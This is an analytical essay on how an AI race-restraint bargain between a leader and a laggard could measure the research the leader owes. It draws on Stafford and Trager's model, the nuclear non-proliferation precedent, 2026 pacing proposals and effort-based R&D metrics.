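# Measuring research gains in an AI development agreement: disclosing milestones or delivering all research up to a date

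## An agreement to trade research for restraint

A technology-sharing bargain is an agreement between two competitors in the same field of research. The one ahead, called the leader, shares some of what it has learned. In return, the one behind, called the laggard, promises to stay out of certain research that could endanger both. In artificial intelligence, the two could be companies or states, and the laggard would give up the work that leads most directly to the most powerful systems. The drafters would have to specify how much research the leader owes, but research has no obvious unit of measurement.

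A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers that a computer adjusts step by step during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training. Developers improve their models partly by using more compute and partly by finding better methods, such as a more efficient design or a better choice of data. Algorithmic progress is improvement in these methods, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same amount. A research gain is anything a party learns or becomes able to do through its research. Both a new set of weights and the discovery that a promising idea fails are research gains.

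### What each side gives and gets

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, then a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI and a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, analysed such a bargain for AI. They imagine two states that accumulate AI knowledge on the way to "transformative AI" (TAI), a breakthrough that ends the race in favour of whoever reaches it first. The smaller discoveries along the way bring immediate economic and military benefits, but some also harm both states, regardless of which one caused the harm. One of their examples is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when stock-trading algorithms drove a wave of selling that briefly wiped out more than a trillion dollars.

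Under the bargain, the laggard stops competing for TAI and receives a growing stock of the leader's lesser discoveries without paying for the research. The leader gives up its monopoly on those discoveries in exchange for a guarantee that it will reach TAI first. Stafford and Trager add that a real agreement might let the laggard continue related research that did not bring it too close to the forbidden technology.

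Neither side has to trust the other's goodwill, because the laggard can go back to racing if the leader stops sharing, and the knowledge it has already received keeps it from falling hopelessly behind. Stafford and Trager see this as the main advantage over paying the laggard to stay out, since a leader that pays in money may pull so far ahead that it no longer has a reason to pay. But the laggard's threat to race must be credible. In some versions of their model, the parties can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither so small that the laggard would rather try to win nor so large that the leader would rather share nothing.

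The simplest reason trading research for restraint would make a race less dangerous is that it reduces duplication. Two racing parties run many of the same experiments. If only one of them does the research and shares it, both can learn at the same expected rate while spending less money and running fewer first trials of risky technology.

Sharing research can also help the laggard avoid accidents. The leader passes on designs it has already used and what it knows about operating them safely, so the laggard need not repeat the leader's mistakes. In the model, received knowledge carries no risk of failure. This seems too optimistic, since a laggard with different staff, different customers and weaker safeguards could presumably have an accident with a design that worked well for the leader.

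The bargain should also reduce the pressure to hurry, leaving more time to think before anyone deploys a risky system. Stafford and Trager think it would reduce the temptation to cut corners on safety too, but they say so in a footnote, and their model does not include spending on safety. The argument about haste is plausible but has less support than the argument about duplication.

The restraint is one-sided, because the leader keeps working towards TAI, alone and with less competition. That will not reassure someone who thinks TAI is dangerous in anybody's hands. Stafford and Trager concede that, for the most dangerous technologies, a total ban on some research may be better for humanity. They also allow that a technology could do so much good for outsiders that slowing it down would leave the world worse off.

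### Where the two rules come from

The players in the model know exactly how much research each has done, because knowledge comes in units that both understand. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that no such units exist in the real world, and they "do not study the question of how research gains might be quantified". They call the question essential for practical applications, but secondary to whether the parties would have any incentive to cooperate.

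They then offer two suggestions, each in one sentence. An agreement might require the leader to hand over "all research product up to a certain date", or the parties might identify particular technological milestones and disclose them according to a schedule. They warn that other strategies may be preferable, and do not return to the matter.

The first suggestion can be called cut-off delivery. Suppose two companies sign an agreement in January 2027 with a cut-off of 31 December 2025. The leader would owe everything its researchers had produced by that date, but nothing they produced later. The phrase "research product" doesn't specify what "everything" includes. It surely covers code and internal papers, probably records of failed experiments, and perhaps model weights. A fixed date produces a single delivery, so the date has to move if the sharing is to continue. The natural arrangement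 is a rolling cut-off that stays a set period behind the present, say twelve months.

Under the second suggestion, milestone disclosure, the same two companies might agree in advance on a list of achievements that count as milestones, such as a training method that halves the compute needed for a given level of ability. They would also set when the leader must disclose each one.

Both rules let the parties trade research without a unit for measuring it. With a cut-off date, they need to establish only when a piece of research was produced, whatever its worth. If they use milestones instead, they decide what is worth sharing when they draw up the list, before anyone signs, and later need to establish only whether a milestone has been reached. Stafford and Trager did not examine whether either method would work between rivals with an incentive to interpret the terms in their own favour.

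*The IAEA Solution* calls for some caution because it is a draft from July 2022, marked as preliminary and not to be cited or distributed without permission. The Centre for the Governance of AI nevertheless offers it openly on its website, and no revised or journal version appears to exist. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled what happens when states learn about each other's capabilities, and found that this knowledge can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Their finding matters for both rules, because any delivery of research also lets the laggard learn something about how far ahead the leader is.

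### The nuclear precedent

The title of the 2022 paper refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps states run them. Stafford and Trager use the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as their precedent. They read it as an agreement in which states with nuclear weapons shared civilian nuclear technology and the other parties agreed not to acquire the weapons.

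The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began as a ban on passing nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it, which the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed between themselves by the end of 1966. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. The superpowers could not ignore them, because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of them could build a bomb within a decade. Washington and Moscow revised the text from the second half of 1967, and the United Nations General Assembly approved it in June 1968 with guarantees on civilian technology. Article IV commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses.

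The historian Dane Swango, whose 2014 article Stafford and Trager discuss, disputes that this was a trade. He argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced the bomb, and notes that it was willing to share nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. If states could get help without renouncing the bomb, the help can hardly have been given in exchange for doing so. Stafford and Trager answer that, whatever Washington intended, the offer of assistance was essential to winning over the states that had to give something up. Swango's own account supports them, since he records that non-aligned states and American allies refused to join a discriminatory system unless they received something in exchange. Later history supports them too. The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that after India's nuclear explosion of 1974, most major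 suppliers began to make assistance conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, and that the prospect of assistance persuaded some states to join. The treaty may therefore have become more of a bargain in practice than it was at the start.

A more serious objection is that the help may have spread the weapons. Stafford and Trager cite statistical studies by Matthew Kroenig, by Matthew Fuhrmann, and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow as evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons and eventually to acquire them. Some of the causation may run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors. Fuhrmann also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. About 40 countries have the capability to build nuclear weapons and nine have done so, though alliances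 explain part of that restraint. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, another paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a "robust debate" over whether the regime built around the IAEA has done more harm than good.

The worry is greater for AI because the research being shared is so closely related to what the agreement forbids. In the model, basic AI knowledge accumulates into TAI. The leader also can't take back what it has shared. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, in the context of missile technology, that a recipient can keep, use and pass on knowledge after a single transfer.

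The treaty also offers little help with measurement. Article IV sets no quantity or timetable for the exchange it promises, so nobody could calculate whether a nuclear state had delivered its share. Measurement happens on the other side of the bargain, where IAEA safeguards cover nuclear material, which can be weighed. The Federation of American Scientists explains that these safeguards serve to deter states from diverting the material into weapons. An AI agreement modelled on the treaty would inherit a vague promise to share and would need its own way to make that promise exact.

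### The position in late 2026

When Stafford and Trager wrote, a negotiated slowdown in AI was mostly a subject for academics. By the summer of 2026, AI companies were discussing it too. On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,386 signatures by September. The signatories warn that AI could soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them. They ask the United States government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of development, which they believe the world lacks. They do not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*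 (2026) describes the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows down alone risks losing.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said within days of one another that AI development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei made the most detailed proposal, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments.

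According to ABC News, Amodei ranked possible agreements for that last stage by difficulty. He considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Among the harder ones was a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, but there is no agreed way to measure how fast an AI system is improving itself. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) complained more generally in November that "no one knows" what pacing means or how to put it into operation.

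Anthropic has since applied a version of this restraint to itself. On 30 November it said that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed the offer as wholly inadequate. Whether or not the rule would slow development much, it is a useful example because the wait is measured in days but starts at a milestone, when Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities".

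A speed limit restrains the leader but, unlike a technology-sharing bargain, transfers no research to anyone. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) perhaps makes the clearest case for offering a rival something in exchange. It argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international deal. Lifland does not propose offering research in exchange for that deal. But a laggard that has to agree to a deal will want something in return, and China's initial reaction was cool. According to a headline in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the proposals a "Cold War tactic".

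No agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to require rival AI developers or rival states to share capability research with each other. In early September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws were still urging the laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Some companies have instead agreed to outside review. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit, assess its models and safety practices. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let American officials examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

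Current policy mostly aims to withhold AI capabilities from rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and Willison (2026) quotes Amodei's call for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Researchers have been more willing to consider sharing safety work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement that commits the follower to the leader's safety research, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats sharing safety methods as a signal of cooperative intentions. The bargain that Stafford and Trager describe goes further, since the leader would have to share knowledge that makes its rival's systems more capable.

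Competitors in other industries have shared research of that kind by contract, but disagreement over the terms can end the arrangement. General Motors and Toyota worked together on fuel cells for more than six years. According to *Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D* (2014), they stopped in 2006 because they could no longer agree on the terms of sharing.

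## The unit of research that the bargain assumes

The bargain that Stafford and Trager describe requires both parties to know how many discoveries the leader has made, how many it has handed over and how many still separate it from the laggard. In their model, both parties know all three numbers. Working through the model step by step gives some idea of how accurate a real count would have to be.

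### A race counted in discoveries

Each party holds a stock of knowledge, measured in whole units. The leader begins with at least one unit more than the laggard, and the difference is the knowledge gap, G. At the start of each period, both parties decide whether to do research, which costs 1. A party that does research makes a discovery with probability ν, which adds one unit to its stock. Otherwise it learns nothing that period.

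A party's research in a given period has probability ϕ of causing a failure, such as an accident with a newly deployed system. Each failure causes a loss of λ to each party, so a party that does research imposes an expected loss of λϕ on itself and the same on its rival.

TAI lies some unknown number of units ahead. Each discovery that no one has made before has probability θ of being TAI. The laggard can't win the race until it has caught up, because the leader has already made the same discoveries without finding TAI. The gap is therefore the number of discoveries the laggard must make before its next one could be TAI.

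Each unit of knowledge produces a benefit of α per period, which goes entirely to the leader if only the leader has the unit and is split equally if both parties have it. In every period after one party reaches TAI, that party receives a prize of τ and the other loses κ, and neither has any more decisions to make. Both parties discount the future by a factor δ, so a benefit one period away is worth δ times the same benefit now.

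At the end of each period, the leader can hand over as many units as it likes, up to the whole gap. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older unit each time it makes a discovery. Suppose the leader has 12 units and the laggard has 10. When the leader finds its thirteenth, it hands over the eleventh, and the gap is still 2. The only exception is the discovery of TAI itself, when the leader shares nothing.

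If the leader makes a discovery and hands over nothing, or if the laggard does any research, the two go back to racing and never cooperate again. Game theorists call this kind of penalty for breach a grim trigger. Depending on the parameters, the laggard may later drop out of the race if it falls far enough behind.

The leader owes a quantity of research, while the laggard only has to abstain. Both still need a unit for measuring the gap between them, because each party's willingness to keep the bargain depends on how large that gap is.

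### Too close and too far

In Stafford and Trager's model, a large gap makes a deal easier when the benefit of each unit of research is small enough. A laggard that is far behind has little hope of winning, so it accepts the bargain, and one that is further behind still may give up even if it gets nothing in return. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar response in races, where an actor that learns it is far behind may cede the prize, which lowers the risk of disaster.

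If failures are costly, the leader may also be willing to share its research even when it is far ahead. At that point it no longer fears losing the race, but it would still rather give away old discoveries than suffer from the laggard's accidents.

When each unit is worth more, the laggard will do research no matter how far behind it is, because the near-term benefits justify it. A deal is then possible only when the gap is small enough to worry the leader but too large to tempt the laggard. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. They find it when discoveries come quickly, any single discovery is unlikely to be TAI, the stakes of TAI are high and the benefit of each unit is in a middle range. Above that range, no gap allows a deal.

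A close laggard is also a concern in related work. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model the decision to deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In their model, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up.

The parties need a much better measure of the gap under the Goldilocks effect than under the Hopeless Laggard effect, because they have to show that the gap is neither too small nor too large, rather than only that it exceeds some minimum.

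### A tolerance of less than one unit

Stafford and Trager illustrate the Goldilocks effect with a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| δ | Weight on the next period relative to this one | 0.95 |
| ν | Chance that a period of research yields a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a discovery at the frontier is TAI | 0.1 |
| λϕ | Expected failure cost to each party from one party's research in one period | 0.25 |
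| α | Benefit of one unit of knowledge per period | 0.9 |
| τ | Winner's prize per period | 1 |
| κ | Loser's loss per period | 4 |

If the gap is 2, both parties cooperate. If it is 1, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is 3 or more, the leader prefers to race.

A discovery that the leader already has is worth 0.45 per period to the laggard forever, or about 8.6 in present value. Each period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, so it brings the laggard about 3.4 on average. That exceeds the 1.25 the laggard loses by doing the research, including its own losses from failures. Research is therefore worthwhile even for a laggard with no hope of reaching TAI, and the leader can't count on the laggard giving up.

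The leader loses the same 0.45 per period for ever with each unit it shares. Losing the race rather than winning it would leave the leader worse off by 5 per period, about eleven times as much, so a modest risk of defeat makes sharing worthwhile. That risk shrinks as the gap grows, until the leader would rather keep its latest gain and accept a race.

In Stafford and Trager's example, miscounting a single unit is enough to break the deal, though they don't draw this conclusion themselves. Suppose the leader makes a discovery that both sides record as one unit but that is really worth two. After the leader hands over one older unit, the true gap is 3, and a leader that realises this will stop sharing. If instead the discovery is counted correctly but the leader hands over two units recorded as one, the gap falls to 1 and the laggard has reason to race.

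This tolerance is not as small as it sounds, because the units in the example are large. A discovery takes two and a half periods of research on average, and the leader needs ten more discoveries to reach TAI, so a one-unit error is a tenth of the expected distance to the end of the race. The whole numbers should also be read with caution, because Stafford and Trager suspect that some of their results for very small gaps are artefacts of counting knowledge in discrete steps.

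The direction of the error also matters, because the parties act on what they believe. The leader will cooperate as long as it thinks the gap is 2 or less, and the laggard as long as it thinks the gap is 2 or more. If both underrate their own positions, a deal can survive at the wrong gap until someone discovers the error. But if both overrate their own positions, the leader may see a gap of 3 and the laggard a gap of 1, and neither will sign although the true gap is 2. Emery-Xu and colleagues note, however, that outside a bargain, a party that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, which increases the risk.

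Some other parameter values leave more room for error, because the middle range contains several gap sizes rather than one. Raising the stakes of TAI increases the largest gap at which the leader will share. Lowering the benefit of each unit reduces both parties' temptation to defect, which widens the range in which both cooperate. If that benefit is low enough, or failures are harmful enough, there is no upper limit on the gap.

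In this example, the leader shares only when the stakes are high. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's loss from 4 to 1 and change nothing else, the leader refuses a deal at every gap, although the laggard would always accept one. The bargain would thus best withstand bad measurement where TAI matters enormously and the lesser discoveries are only moderately valuable. The second condition looks doubtful for AI, because its lesser discoveries already support a large industry.

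The penalty makes errors more damaging. Under a grim trigger, the parties either cooperate fully or race permanently, so a dispute over a unit of research has the same result as a deliberate breach. A real agreement would presumably have some procedure for disputes before anyone resumed racing.

### What a unit has to be

For the model to describe a real agreement, a unit of research needs five properties:

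- The parties can count it.
- Every unit has the same value.
- The units come in a fixed order, with each discovery building on the last.
- The leader can pass a unit on without any of it being lost.
- Both parties understand the unit in the same way.

Most of Stafford and Trager's assumptions are not unusual. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), a two-state model, uses a capability gap to determine each side's chance of winning. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has no separate discoveries. Its two firms choose a speed of development between zero and one, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a unit of research is one period of work at full speed.

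That removes the problem of deciding what counts as a discovery, but each firm must still be able to measure its rival's capability on a common scale. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a delay. If the risk of disaster is moderate, mutual restraint survives only when the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival responds. If the risk is high enough, restraint can survive any delay.

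### Counting discoveries and weighing them

It is hard to say where one discovery ends and the next begins. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations had reduced the compute needed to train language models. They took a small modern model, changed its components one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. They express the results as compute-equivalent gains, the factor by which compute would have to rise to match the benefit of a better method.

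Multiplying the individual gains together predicted an improvement of 21.7 times over an older kind of model, but the measured improvement from all the changes together was only 7.9 times. Some of the gains evidently overlapped. If a leader handed over the innovations one by one and received credit for each at its separately measured value, it would be credited with far more than it had delivered.

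Failed experiments are also hard to count. In the model, a period without a discovery adds nothing to a party's stock, but real researchers learn from an idea that does not work, and a rival that receives the result can avoid trying the same idea. Counting only successes would ignore this benefit, but if failures also counted, the leader could meet its obligation with failed experiments.

The assumption of equal value fits even worse. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Moving from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of 352 when they extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets. Dividing compute better between model size and training data reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. Together these two changes account for 88% of the progress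 they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. A leader that owed "one older unit" would be tempted to hand over a slightly better learning-rate schedule and keep its equivalent of the Transformer.

The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the largest figures come from extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data selection, and their study stops at 2023, before much of the recent work on reinforcement learning. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the finding that a few innovations matter far more than the rest remained when they varied their main assumption by a quarter in either direction.

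This unevenness could make an agreement easier in one respect. If a handful of innovations bring most of the gains, the parties could track only those. But these innovations are hard to recognise in time. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation whose benefits grow with scale may look modest in a small test, so even an honest leader might not know for a while how important the innovation is.

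The same discovery may also be worth different amounts to the two parties. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one, so a leader with far more compute than the laggard would probably get much more out of the same method. Stafford and Trager's model instead gives each party exactly α/2 from a unit that both hold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, but offers another possible reason. Developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were scaling up. If compute were scarce, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A laggard short of compute could then need different kinds of discoveries from those its partner is making.

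### Discoveries without a single order

Stafford and Trager say in a footnote that their units don't represent all AI technology, only knowledge in a particular domain where each discovery builds directly on the one before. Without such an order, it is unclear what "one unit of less advanced knowledge" would mean.

Much AI research doesn't form a ladder of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues could swap the activation function, the method of encoding word positions or the optimiser separately, which would be impossible if each had depended on the previous one. Two laboratories can make such improvements in a different order, so each can have some that the other lacks. To express the gap between them as a number, someone has to decide how to weigh one laboratory's extra improvements against the other's.

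The same is true of what finished models can do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the United States government, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's model scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on one set of competition mathematics problems (97% to 92%), but lower on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another (44% to 60%).

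The parties could restore some order by limiting their agreement to a narrow field, such as methods for training language models more efficiently. But the gap between them matters because it indicates who would win a race to TAI, and a gap in a narrower field is weaker evidence of that.

### Transfer with and without an agreement

In the model, a unit of research that the leader hands over is immediately as useful to the laggard as one the laggard discovered itself. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) lists some reasons why an AI innovation may not spread so easily. The innovation may depend on private data, or suit only one firm's combination of models, hardware and the software that lets a model act as an agent. A leader could fully describe such an innovation to its rival, and the rival could still get little of it to work.

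Knowledge also spreads when nobody has agreed to share it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan assumes that a follower progresses partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. In Gan's illustrative scenario, diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining capability gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. Gan derived the 81% from assumptions about the follower's lag and how long it would take to catch up, rather than measuring it.

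tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) give a more concrete account in a LessWrong post of 1 December, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. They divide the capabilities of Chinese models into those that China produced with its own compute, talent and data, and those it derived from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation.

Stafford and Trager's sharing rule keeps the gap constant only if the laggard gets all its new knowledge from the leader's deliveries. If the laggard gains a unit some other way while the leader still delivers one for each discovery, the gap narrows. In the worked example, one leaked unit would be enough to make a laggard race when it would otherwise have accepted the bargain.

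### One model, three gaps

The parties would still need to agree on how far apart they were, and the evaluations of DeepSeek V4 suggest that this could be hard. CAISI's tests put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's self-reported results put it about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek's technical paper put the gap at three to six months.

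The disagreement was mostly about which tests should count. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on a well-known science benchmark. DeepSeek had chosen the tests it published, while CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. CAISI's approach seems more reliable, since a developer can tune a model to a public test or leave out tests it does badly on. But CAISI belongs to one of the governments in the race, and a Chinese negotiator would hardly accept it as neutral.

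The direction of the errors is also unhelpful for a bargain. The gap looks narrow in the laggard's own results and wide in the leader's tests, and in Stafford and Trager's example this combination leads both parties to defect. Published scores are partly advertising, though, and DeepSeek's engineers may privately hold a more sober view, as their estimate of three to six months suggests.

A neutral index would help, though it would not settle whether to express the gap in points or months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale. By that measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to fourteen. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI finds that models with openly available weights have trailed the best closed models in 2026 by an average of four months, or eight points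 on its scale, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But those two models came out about eight months apart, so points and months don't convert at a fixed rate.

A gap can also appear to change very quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the result, although earlier estimates had put China six to twelve months behind. The headline overstated the evidence, since the article's wider comparison put Kimi ahead of Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8, rather than its newest model. But a government that had signed an agreement in June assuming a nine-month lead would have faced difficult questions.

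Even if the parties agree on the size of the present gap, it might be the wrong figure to use. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard two units behind always needs an average of five periods of research to reach the leader's present position, because the chance of a discovery never changes. Gan distinguishes the capability gap from the time the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, because diffusion slows as the gap closes.

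If both sides pause while their stocks of computer chips keep growing, the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, even though the capability gap stays the same. The laggard's temptation to race would presumably depend on the catch-up time, and the change in that time would not show up in even a perfect count of discoveries. Tilmanr and Schaeffer similarly argue that the important policy question is what the gap would become if American companies slowed down, rather than how many months it is today.

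### Who is ahead, and how far there is to go

In their closing discussion, Stafford and Trager distinguish between what the parties might know about their position relative to each other and what they might know about how to reach TAI. The distinction matters because a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information could make a race more dangerous. Stafford and Trager argue that the danger in that model arose because competitors knew exactly what they had to do to beat each other, and because doing slightly more than a rival was certain to win everything. They argue that it did not come directly from knowing who was ahead.

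Stafford and Trager thought this a poor description of AI, at least in the near term, because nobody knew what TAI would require. In their own model, the parties learn where the threshold is only when one of them reaches it. The chance that the next discovery is TAI never changes, so in the worked example, a leader that has just made its fiftieth discovery expects to need ten more, as it did after its first.

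This assumption protects the bargain because neither party ever knows that TAI is close. If the leader learned that it was two discoveries from TAI, the laggard might conclude that it had to race immediately or lose its chance, and the leader would have little to fear from a breakdown. The parties may not always lack this knowledge. Gan's model already measures progress between two named milestones, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Naming the final milestone does not show what research is needed to reach it, but a party that could measure its remaining distance on such a scale would have information that Stafford and Trager's players never have.

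## Measuring research by the effort put in

If the parties cannot agree on how to count discoveries, they could measure the effort put into looking for them, as Fudenberg and Koh do in their model.

A real agreement could measure research effort by any of four quantities: researcher-years (the number of researchers multiplied by how long they work), each side's spending, the compute used for experiments, or each company's research share. Research share is the fraction of a company's compute that goes to research rather than to serving customers. The main advantage of all four is that nobody has to judge what the research found.

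### The official definitions

Governments have compared research effort across countries since the 1960s. They mostly use definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* counts work as research and experimental development (R&D) if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

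The manual's main measure of staff is the full-time equivalent. It is the hours people actually spend on R&D in a period, usually a year, divided by the hours a full-time person conventionally works in that period. A full-time employee who gives 30% of the year to research counts as 0.3. Someone who works 40% of full time, and spends 60% of that on research for half the year, counts as 0.12. This corrects for the faults of a simple headcount, which would exaggerate the effort if it included everyone who does any research, and would miss a good deal of it if it included only people whose main job is research.

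The OECD measures R&D spending by adding an organisation's current and capital spending on the R&D it performs itself, whoever pays for it. Current spending covers salaries, materials and rent, while capital spending covers buildings, equipment and long-lived software. The total leaves out depreciation, so a company that buys $1 billion of chips for research records the whole price in the year of purchase, while a company that rents the same chips records the rent each year. Under an AI agreement that used this measure, the buyer could seem to put far more into research than the renter one year and far less the next, even if the two companies ran identical experiments.

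The cost of shared equipment is also hard to assign. When a computer serves both research and other work, the manual suggests dividing its cost, for instance by the proportion of staff using it who do research. Dividing by staff makes little sense for a data centre that uses the same chips to train models and answer customers' questions, and a log of computing jobs would be a better guide. Software in general is hard to fit into these statistics, and a draft annex to the manual, OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2024), calls for a review of how statisticians count it.

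### Effective researchers

A staff count ignores equipment, and a spending total rises whenever salaries do. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) deal with both problems in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. They call the result the effective number of researchers. The OECD explains that this is the number of scientists the money could have hired rather than the number at work. If a company spends $3 billion a year on research and a researcher costs $1 million a year, it has 3,000 effective researchers, even if it employs only 500 and spends the rest of the money on compute.

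Dividing by the wage removes the effect of rising pay and puts people and equipment on one scale. The measure also partly accounts for talent. If a company hires the best people first and pays later recruits less, the later recruits add less to the total, whereas in a headcount each person adds the same amount.

Comparisons between countries depend heavily on which wage the parties choose. Suppose an American and a Chinese company each buy $900 million of compute at the same price, and a researcher costs $600,000 in the United States and $300,000 in China. Dividing by local wages counts the same compute as 1,500 effective researchers for the American company and 3,000 for the Chinese one. Bloom and colleagues used the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree and got similar results with GDP per person. But they were trying to identify a long-term trend, and two rivals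 arguing over a debt would need a more exact figure.

### Why equal effort brings unequal gains

Stafford and Trager's example shows how much luck matters. A period of research yields a discovery 40% of the time, so ten periods yield four on average. If the parties counted only effort, the leader would hand over four older units of research after ten periods. The gap would stay at 2, the only size at which both cooperate, if the leader had made exactly four discoveries. The chance of that is about 25%, and the chance that the count would be wrong by two or more is one in three. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the bargain depends on the absolute gap, and the absolute error tends to grow even though it shrinks as a percentage of all discoveries.

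Researchers also differ in skill and in their judgement about which experiments to run. Pay reflects some of this, but only roughly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that a major breakthrough can follow a long period without apparent results, and that it is hard to say who in a team deserves credit for one.

Duplicated work also weakens the link between effort and progress. Two laboratories that each spend 1,000 researcher-years on the same idea have not made 2,000 researcher-years of progress. Economists sometimes allow for this by making the output of ideas proportional to S^λ, where S is the number of researchers and λ is less than one. If λ is 3/4, doubling the number of researchers produces about 1.7 times as many ideas. Bloom and colleagues assume no such loss in their main results and use 3/4 only as a check. They report no consensus on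 the right value, and note that one economist considered a value above one because researchers may help each other.

The returns to research effort can also fall. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The yield of a given effort had therefore halved roughly every ten years. The factor of 18 depends heavily on whose spending they included. It fell to 8 when they weighted each company's research by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. When they applied the same weighting to Intel and AMD alone, it rose to 352, largely because Intel was tiny in 1971. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly disagree about which subsidiaries, suppliers and university partners to include.

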